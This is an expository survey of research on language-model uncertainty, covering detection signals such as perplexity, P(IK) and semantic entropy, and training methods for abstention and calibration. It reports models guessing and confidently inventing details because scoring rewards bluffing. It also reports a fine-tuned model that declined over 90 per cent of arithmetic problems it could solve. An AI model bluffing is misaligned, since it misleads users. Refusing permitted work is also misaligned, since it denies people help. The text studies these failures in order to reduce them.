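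Statisticians distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more information, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that the boundary depends on the analysis. A coin toss is normally aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Hugh's birth year doesn't fit either category neatly. He was born in one particular year, so in principle the uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, but if the charter has burned, no further research will reduce it.

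Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tried to separate a model's epistemic uncertainty from its aleatoric uncertainty. A model can be uncertain after "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it lacks a fact, which is epistemic, and after "Vänern is" because many continuations are equally good, which is aleatoric. The degree of uncertainty doesn't show which kind it is, so the researchers compared a small model with a much larger one, such as the 7-billion and 65-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. Such places tended to be dates, people and technical terms. Where both models were uncertain, they counted the uncertainty as roughly aleatoric.

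They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict these labels from the small model alone. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.9. AUROC, the measure used in most of the research on such signals, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen case of one kind higher than a randomly chosen case of the other. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

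So models carry some information about why they are uncertain, but the method would mislabel Hugh's birth year. Neither model has access to the charter, so both would be uncertain, and the method would put a documented date in the same class as open-ended text. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their large models also lack knowledge, which adds errors to the labels. They also tried a method without labels, in which they put a candidate answer into the prompt and repeated the original text. They expected a model that lacked the fact to copy the candidate, and this test predicted the larger model's certainty better than chance. A model given "1343" for Hugh would presumably copy it whether or not the charter survived.

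### The Classical Chinese experiment

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, tested whether a model's internal signs of unfamiliarity turn into words of doubt without any post-training. Their model has 318 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained it from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, the literary language of China from antiquity until the early twentieth century. The training text included dynastic histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist sutras, medical works and poems. It makes up a large part of all digitised Classical Chinese, and the researchers could search it to see what the model had been trained on. The language also has many set phrases for ignorance, such as 不知 ("do not know") and 未闻 ("have not heard").

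For the internal side of the experiment they measured *perplexity*, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p(w_k \mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is the average pretraining penalty, converted back from logarithms. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave each token an average probability of 1 per cent, using the geometric mean.

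The researchers wrote three sets of 92 historical prompts. The real prompts describe documented events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi in the second year of the Yuanshou era. The fabricated prompts describe events that never happened, such as Emperor Taizong of the Tang dynasty sending the general Li Jing to fight the Arab Empire. The half-fabricated prompts add an invented action to a real event. For example, the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination in 1057, but the prompt adds that he presented "the art of flight".

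Mean perplexity was 31.3 for the real prompts, 74.7 for the fabricated ones and 132.8 for the half-fabricated ones. The ratio of fabricated to real was 2.39, a statistically significant difference (p = 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹). Chen and colleagues suggest that the half-fabricated prompts scored highest because a familiar name and date make certain continuations likely, and the invented action is not among them. These figures show how the model processed the prompts, before it had written anything.

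The team measured expressed doubt with a separate set of questions. At seven points during training, they generated 30 to 50 continuations of each question and counted those with phrases expressing ignorance or hesitation. The familiar questions covered subjects that Classical Chinese authors wrote about, while the unfamiliar ones covered things such as the internet, mobile phones and Bitcoin. These phrases appeared in 8.3 per cent of answers to familiar questions and 3.5 per cent of answers to unfamiliar ones. When asked what the internet was, the model wrote in the style of a Qing dynasty official, setting out regulations for manufacturing and transporting goods.

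The difference runs in the wrong direction because of how the old authors used these phrases. In the histories, a minister often begins detailed advice to the emperor with "this foolish minister does not know". The model learned the phrase as a courtesy that belongs in familiar kinds of dialogue. Chen and colleagues call this the "humility paradox", though they describe the result as only suggestive, because seven snapshots of one training run are not independent experiments. On a small set of prompts followed through training, the ratio of fabricated to real perplexity rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of doubt on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2 and 8 per cent with no upward trend.

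They repeated both tests on seven older models that also had no post-training: four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, trained on English web pages, and three Japanese models from the company rinna.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity ratio, fabricated to real | Doubt, familiar questions (%) | Doubt, unfamiliar questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
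| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

All but the two smallest Japanese models, six of the eight tested, gave fabricated history a significantly higher perplexity than real history. None expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions than familiar ones. GPT-2 XL came closest, but its difference could easily be due to chance. The tests of doubt were small, with only five familiar and five unfamiliar questions in Japanese, so they could have missed a modest effect.

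The results match the prediction from pretraining theory that statements of ignorance appear in a base model's output about as often as in its training text, and in the same places. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has to be trained specifically to express uncertainty, and the evidence supports this for these eight models. The perplexity result is harder to interpret.

The result holds on average, but perplexities vary widely within each group. If they are normally distributed, a random fabricated prompt would have a higher perplexity than a random real one only about 77 per cent of the time. A false prompt can therefore have a lower perplexity than a true one. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 7.9 for a prompt stating that Napoleon was the first person to send an email, and 9.3 for one stating that the American colonies declared independence in 1776.

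Another difficulty is that many of the invented prompts are absurd. A gift of the art of flight may be unexpected because people can't fly, whether or not any source mentions such a gift. Two half-fabricated prompts suggest how much this matters. Both begin with the admiral Zheng He's voyage in the third year of the Yongle era. When he returns with the art of flight, the perplexity is 133.7, and when he presents the emperor with a telescope, it is 41.8. The wording also differs in other ways, so this is only a hint. But absurdity can't be the whole explanation. Chronicles regularly report dragons, and a prompt in which the first Song emperor rides one around the empire scored 28.1, close to the 27.1 for Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks.

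Perplexity seems to reflect what chroniclers tend to write. A search of the training text supports this. The phrase for Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi occurs 40 times, and the phrase for a campaign against the Arab Empire never occurs. The prompt about Li Jing fighting the Arabs would have the same perplexity if he had really fought them and every record of it had been lost. The invented details that cause trouble for historians are much more ordinary than flying poets, such as a plausible appointment or a likely date. A stronger test would use events that could easily have happened but that no source mentions.

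Counting phrases is a crude way to detect doubt, as Chen and colleagues admit. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of four Polish models, Brzezinka (2026) first searched for six such phrases. The only match was a song title, and the search missed both real refusals. But judging by the sample outputs Chen and colleagues published, better counting would be unlikely to reverse their result. GPT-2 XL continued the opening "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people" and a figure for population density.

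The largest of the eight models dates from 2019. Chen and colleagues doubt that larger models would behave differently, since they saw no improvement with size. By the time they published, though, other researchers had been studying much larger models for several years and had found better signals than a prompt's perplexity.

### Asking a model whether it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability it gave to "true" P(True). When the prompt included worked examples, P(True) was fairly well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50 per cent were much more likely to be right than answers in general. On short questions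 it helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. Samples such as "James Monroe", "John Adams" and two instances of "Thomas Jefferson" give the model partial information about how its answers are distributed.

Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", doesn't require a proposed answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and recorded the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, P(IK) distinguished the ones the model could answer from the ones it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that answered the question.

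The model's estimate of whether it could answer a question transferred unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.606 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, not far above chance. It rose to 0.853 when the training included that task as well. An estimate trained on quiz questions may therefore be unreliable for questions about manorial accounts. Kadavath and colleagues also note that the model might be learning how hard a question is for anyone, rather than whether it can answer the question itself. They compared two models with different pretraining text and found that each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

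"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports a side experiment that replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. This matters more for history than for trivia, because "no record survives" is a similar answer that also rejects every candidate. P(IK) can't supply that answer either. It was trained on trivia questions that all have answers, so a low score for Hugh's birth year would mean only that the model is likely to get the year wrong.

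### Disagreement between samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning, so entropy calculated from the strings exaggerates the disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method has three steps:

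1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups.

A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group and works about as well. If seven of ten answers put Shakespeare in Stratford, however worded, and three put him in London, the *semantic entropy* is 0.61. Ten different birth years for Hugh would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

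Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). The researchers also tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers. Semantic entropy again identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether each was true.

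Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method detects what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It can also raise false alarms over dates. When some answers dated the start of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method treated them as disagreeing. Historians' sources often differ in precision in the same way.

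They also state that they don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Hugh's birth year would get a high score in both versions of the archive story. A disputed question could too, since a model trained on rival accounts of who wrote *Groatsworth* might answer "Chettle" in some samples and "Nashe" in others. That variation would reflect a real disagreement among scholars, and a system that treated it as a sign of error would suppress the most informative part of the answer.

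### Familiar names

The signals so far come from a model's outputs or from classifiers that researchers train. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small post-trained model, declined to answer questions. The researchers identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affect one another. They found a circuit, on by default, that led the model to reply that it had too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated features for known people, which switched the circuit off. A question about Michael Batkin didn't activate those features, so the circuit stayed on and the model declined to answer.

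The team tested this explanation by artificially activating the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then answered quite consistently that he plays chess. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the features changes the answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

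The circuit responds to whether the name is familiar, not whether the model has learned the fact in question. It can misfire when a model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, switching off the default reply so that the model makes up an answer. If the same mechanism applies to historical figures, the default should work best for someone like Dorothy Soer, whose name rarely appears in writing, and worst for minor questions about famous people. A question about what Shakespeare ate on a particular day in 1587 might turn off the default because his name is so familiar, even though no evidence exists. Questions about his lost years as a whole are safer, because the gap in the evidence is itself well known.

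Brzezinka measured how far familiarity and accuracy can diverge by asking four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters to identify athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The names were well-known, obscure or invented, with 42 of each kind in each field. A simple measure of how concentrated the models' internal activity was, taken before they produced any answer, distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 or more. It distinguished famous names from obscure real ones equally well, which counts against the worry that such signals only detect odd-looking inventions. But since both comparisons have famous names on one side, the result also means that the signal detects fame. A historian would want to distinguish obscure real people from people who never existed.

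The familiarity signal was nearly perfect even in the smallest model, but accuracy was much lower. Under strict marking, which required all five sampled answers to be right, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct on none of the 42 famous athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter model on 19. More lenient marking raised these figures to 6 and 33. In many of the errors, the model identified the athlete correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Within the famous group, the internal measures were inconsistent at separating right answers from wrong ones, and semantic entropy did better.

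Although these models had been through post-training, they refused twice and hedged once across 2,520 answers about athletes. Two thirds of those answers were about obscure or invented people. Anthropic found that Claude's familiarity signal was linked to its answer, but the developers of these models had evidently not created the same link. Whether a model declines to answer therefore depends a great deal on its training.

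### Reasoning models that answer anyway

Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to detect that a question has no answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mathematical problems made unsolvable, for instance by removing a necessary number. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information. Individual models did so in only 17 to 54 per cent of cases.

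Some of the failures involved invented details. In a problem about buying an appliance, one model added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the text and used it to calculate an answer. In other cases, the model kept returning to the missing information until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have run out of tokens, it could correctly answer "I don't know" at one of these points, and it could often explain what was missing. Probes of the models' internal activity also distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, with more than 80 per cent accuracy for most models by the end of the reasoning. The probes may partly have been detecting words the model had just written, such as a remark that information was missing. Even so, the final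 answer often failed to reflect what the reasoning had already established.

Liu and colleagues found that the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability when they went on to answer. A system that monitored the internal signal and prompted the model to abstain raised the weakest model's abstention rate from 17 to 61 per cent and the strongest's from 54 to 78 per cent. Accuracy on solvable problems changed by less than three percentage points. The signal was therefore usable, but the models had not learned to act on it.

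It is unclear how far this applies to history. A careful reader can see that a mathematical problem lacks a number, because everything relevant is on the page. But nothing in the question "When was Hugh of Thaxted born?" shows that the evidence is missing. A model would have to infer that from what it has learned about the archives, and the probes were trained on a different kind of gap.

### Errors that a model repeats

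All of these signals work best when a wrong answer comes with some sign of uncertainty. But *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) showed that models can hallucinate with high certainty even on questions they can answer correctly, and that existing remedies do little about such errors. *HACK* (2025) estimated that between 9 and 43 per cent of hallucinations about facts the models had learned came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

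Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that stay the same from sample to sample. They took a model's most likely answer to a trivia or science question and drew fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all the others meant the same thing, they called the error *self-consistent*. They then measured how well several methods could tell correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROC figures for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on trivia questions:

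| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy drops from almost the best method to little better than chance because of how it works. If all the answers agree, they form one group, and the entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong. On some other combinations of model and question set, its score fell below 0.5, so the repeated errors looked more reliable than the correct answers. The probe also lost accuracy, but it held up best of the methods that use a single model, which suggests that some trace of the error remains in the model's internal activity.

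Tan and colleagues tested two model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors may therefore be ones that sampling can't detect. Tan and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they mention common misconceptions in the training text as a possibility.

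That possibility is serious for history, where some questions have a popular answer and no evidence. A model that has learned Rowe's story might reply ten times out of ten that Shakespeare left Stratford because he had poached Sir Thomas Lucy's deer, which would give a semantic entropy of zero. P(True) might also be high, because the answer matches so much of the model's training text. By these measures, a legend that writers have repeated for three centuries is hard to tell from a fact recorded in a parish register.

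A second model can help when errors are peculiar to the first. A large Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 repeated one, which is why adding a probe of a second model improved the results. But those were quiz questions with correct answers that the second model might have learned. Models from different companies have probably all learned the poaching story, so their agreement would provide no evidence beyond Rowe's account.

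## Training models to admit what they do not know

During post-training, developers can connect a model's internal signs of uncertainty to words such as "I don't know". Their success depends largely on how they score answers, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented details.

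Suppose a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, that answer earns $p$ points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing scores better on average however small $p$ is. For Hugh of Thaxted, the imaginary mason, the most likely birth year was 1330, with a probability of 12 per cent, so answering "1330" earns an average of 0.12 points.

A penalty for errors can make abstaining the better choice. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is the confidence an answer should require. A model that answers then expects

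$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model that is 80 per cent sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70 per cent sure expects −0.2 and should abstain. Guessing "1330" would lose 2.52 points on average.

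Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question, much as some school examinations have announced that they deduct marks for errors. They want this done in the mainstream benchmarks, because a few extra hallucination tests will have little influence while the main ones reward guessing. A stated threshold also allows vaguer answers, since the best response is the most useful one that the model is at least $t$ confident in. No single year for Hugh reaches a probability of 75 per cent, but "between 1325 and 1348" has a probability of 76 per cent, and a grader that accepts ranges could give it credit.

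Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect of scoring with two OpenAI models from 2025 and a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. The last two columns apply the two scoring rules to their results for every hundred questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −56 |

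Right-or-wrong scoring puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. With the penalty, o4-mini falls behind, and both models score below zero, the score of a program that always abstains. Even the more cautious model was wrong in over half of the answers it gave.

### How preference data discourages hedging

Some post-training relies on human judgement instead of an answer key. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the assistant learns not to hedge.

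There is good evidence that reward models and human annotators penalise expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared plain statements with ones that contained "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", or "weakeners", such as "I think". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with strengtheners 0.82, and it scored weakeners lowest. Human annotators also penalised doubt, but they did not reward displays of certainty, since strengtheners were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. Models trained on human feedback used more strengtheners than weakeners, while models without that training did the opposite.

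Numerical confidence has a similar problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added confidence scores to the answers in a standard test of reward models and found that the reward models preferred answers with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality.

Newer work has found the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) presented reward models with the same answer in a direct form and in a hedged form that began with words like "I'm not entirely sure". Every model tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the right answer was the hedged one. The researchers then located the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to hedging and corrected for it. This reduced the bias, and the corrected models favoured hedging more strongly where they were uncertain.

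Reward models penalise the words "perhaps" and "probably", which historians use to show how far the evidence goes. "Probably born between 1325 and 1345" is likely to score worse than "born in 1330", especially if the annotators can't check either date.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar questions

A more direct method is to put "I don't know" into the sample answers used for *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) showed that the results depend heavily on which questions get this answer.

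If a fine-tuning question asks for a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, the model has no basis for the correct answer, but it can still lower its training penalty by learning what sort of answer such questions usually get. Kang and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice fine-tuning data, arranged so that the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, in equal numbers. On new questions, the model picked the right letter when the subject was familiar, but as the questions became less familiar, its answers moved closer to an even split between B and C.

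They then fine-tuned three copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on trivia questions. To measure how unfamiliar each question was, they sampled twelve answers to it from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. They trained the first copy on the correct answer to every question. For the second, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". For the third, they used the same number of "I don't know" labels but placed them at random.

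On unfamiliar test questions, the first copy mostly gave wrong answers and the second increasingly abstained. The third abstained about equally often whether it knew the answer or not. Fine-tuning a model on correct facts it had not already learned can therefore teach it to invent details. Adding "I don't know" answers to the data helps only when those answers are paired with questions the model can recognise as unfamiliar.

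Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) turned the same idea into a training method, *R-Tuning*. They asked a pretrained model every question in a training set and sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly. In the main version, each example keeps its correct answer and ends with "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A second version, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answers to the questions the model got wrong with phrases such as "The answer is unknown".

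The method also worked on questions that nobody could answer. Zhang and colleagues tested it on questions with a false premise (why mice can catch cats), questions about an invented animal (the lifespan of the "Leogoteo") and other unanswerable questions. The main version, with 13 billion parameters, refused 96 to 98 per cent of the questions in each set. A model with ordinary fine-tuning refused 2 to 12 per cent, although the prompt allowed it to refuse.

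The second version shows the cost most clearly. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model on questions about facts such as people's nationalities, as shares of all the questions (calculated from the published accuracy and answer rates):

| Test questions | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as in training | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5 | 33.5 | 0 |
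| Same subjects as in training | R-Tuning-R | 38.3 | 5.7 | 56.0 |
| New subjects | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 | 58.2 | 0 |
| New subjects | R-Tuning-R | 23.0 | 7.2 | 69.8 |

R-Tuning-R removed more than 80 per cent of the errors, but also over 40 per cent of the right answers. Part of the drop in right answers occurred because training replaced the labels on questions the model got wrong, so it never saw the correct answers to them.

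Longer texts need a different approach because a biography, for example, mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Kang and colleagues trained a model to write biographies and film or book plots, using a reward model meant to give 2 points for every true fact and deduct 3 for every false one. But the reward model had gaps in its knowledge too. When it was trained on text from a more knowledgeable model, it learned to give high scores to facts it couldn't check. The researchers instead trained it on text from the pretrained model it was built on, where unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to give such claims low scores.

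With this cautious reward model, the share of true facts in biographies was 64 per cent, compared with 47 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. In plots, it rose from 45 to 80 per cent. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. This is safer, but the text doesn't show where a detail is missing. A reader of such a biography couldn't tell whether it lacks a birth date because the model was unsure, because no record survives, or because the date seemed unimportant.

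### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

Reasoning models get much of their ability from *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers usually choose problems with definite answers that a program can check, so the model is never rewarded on those problems for answering "I don't know."

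Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning affected refusal rates in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions, and tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions. Refusal rates fell by 80 per cent or more in some cases, and none of the trained models refused more than 16 per cent of the questions in any set.

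To remedy this, they made some of the training problems unanswerable by having OpenAI's o3-mini delete a necessary detail, make a condition vague or introduce a contradiction. One problem was to find the number someone had erased from a run of consecutive integers, and o3-mini deleted the information about where the run began. After ordinary training, a model assumed that there were eighteen numbers and answered 37. After training that included rewritten problems, it worked out that many solutions were possible and answered "I don't know". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems by hand and judged about 87 per cent to be correct.

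Replacing a tenth of the training problems in this way raised one 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 8 to 85 per cent on unanswerable arithmetic, and from 9 to 99 per cent on factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located. The smallest model reached only 4 and 35 per cent. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by up to 5 percentage points on a set of school arithmetic problems and by up to 10 on a set of only 40 competition problems.

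The 99 per cent figure needs some caution because all the solvable problems in the evaluation came from mathematics and physics. The results don't show whether the model had also started to refuse ordinary factual questions that it could answer. The reward also still favours guessing on solvable problems, since "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn zero. The model learns to recognise faulty questions, which is a different skill from recognising when it lacks the answer to a sound one.

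### Rewards with three outcomes

To teach the second skill, developers can give abstaining a higher reward than an error. Kang and colleagues compared two scoring schemes on trivia questions. In both, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, the model abstained more often as questions became less familiar. By the rule for penalties, answering is worthwhile under the second scheme when confidence is above 60 per cent.

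*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler scheme, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50 per cent. The training software samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, right-or-wrong scoring gives both the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under TruthRL's scoring, the abstention is above average, so training makes it more likely. If a group consists of an abstention and a right answer, the abstention is below average and becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions where its attempts fail.

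They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on that set and three others. These are the average results for a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and no documents to consult:

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
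| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, three outcomes | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The three-outcome reward cut errors by more than half compared with the original model and kept nearly all the right answers. Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, and 7.8 points lower when the models could consult retrieved documents.

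The fine-tuned model in the third row, which Wei and colleagues trained in the manner of R-Tuning, also declined school arithmetic problems that the original model could solve. The original model solved 83.0 per cent of the set, while the fine-tuned model solved only 2.4 per cent and declined 91.3 per cent. Fine-tuning on short factual answers caused part of the drop, since the model fine-tuned on correct answers alone solved only 16.3 per cent. The three-outcome version solved 84.6 per cent and declined 2.7 per cent.

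Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining and concluded that zero works better. But they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes that an error deducts one point. Half a point for abstaining creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3 points for an error, so it favours answering only when the model is more than 75 per cent confident. On the original question set, with documents, it lowered errors from 19.4 to 15.8 per cent and right answers from 56.6 to 50.5 per cent. This result is worse by the researchers' measure, but better if each error deducts 3 points, with a score of 3.1 instead of −1.6. The best reward depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a false date in a reference work may do more harm than a lost point in a quiz.

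### Rewards for stated confidence

Abstention divides answers into two groups, those above the threshold and those below it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to give a numerical confidence with its answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the *Brier score*, a measure developed for judging forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81, while one given with 20 per cent confidence scores 0.04.

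The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so a model scores highest on average when it states its confidence accurately. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right. A model that answered "1330" for Hugh would score about 0.01 points on average if it stated 12 per cent confidence, and −0.59 if it stated 90 per cent.

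Some scoring rules that reward honest forecasts don't work here. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that reports 50 per cent confidence in an answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would average 0.5 points for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. It could raise that to zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

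For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

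Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward produced an accuracy of 63.0 per cent and a calibration gap of 0.37, about the gap a model would have if it claimed certainty every time. RLCR reduced the gap to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1 per cent. On six other question sets, RLCR's average gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before any training. Even with RLCR, a model's stated confidence in an unfamiliar field could be wrong by about 20 percentage points on average.

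A well-calibrated model can also be poor at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that gives 62 per cent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated if 62 per cent of them are right, but its confidence doesn't help decide which answers to trust. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance, and RLCR scored 0.69 on the original questions.

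Removing paragraphs from the questions resembles losing historical documents, and the training encouraged the model to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. But the answer key stayed the same, so a lucky guess still counted as right.

### Learning when to give up

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that rewards with three outcomes can fail badly. Its scheme gives 1 point for success, 0 for an error and $c$ points for a safe "fallback", such as abstaining. Attempting a problem earns more on average than the fallback only when the chance of success is above $c$, so $c$ plays the same role as the threshold $t$.

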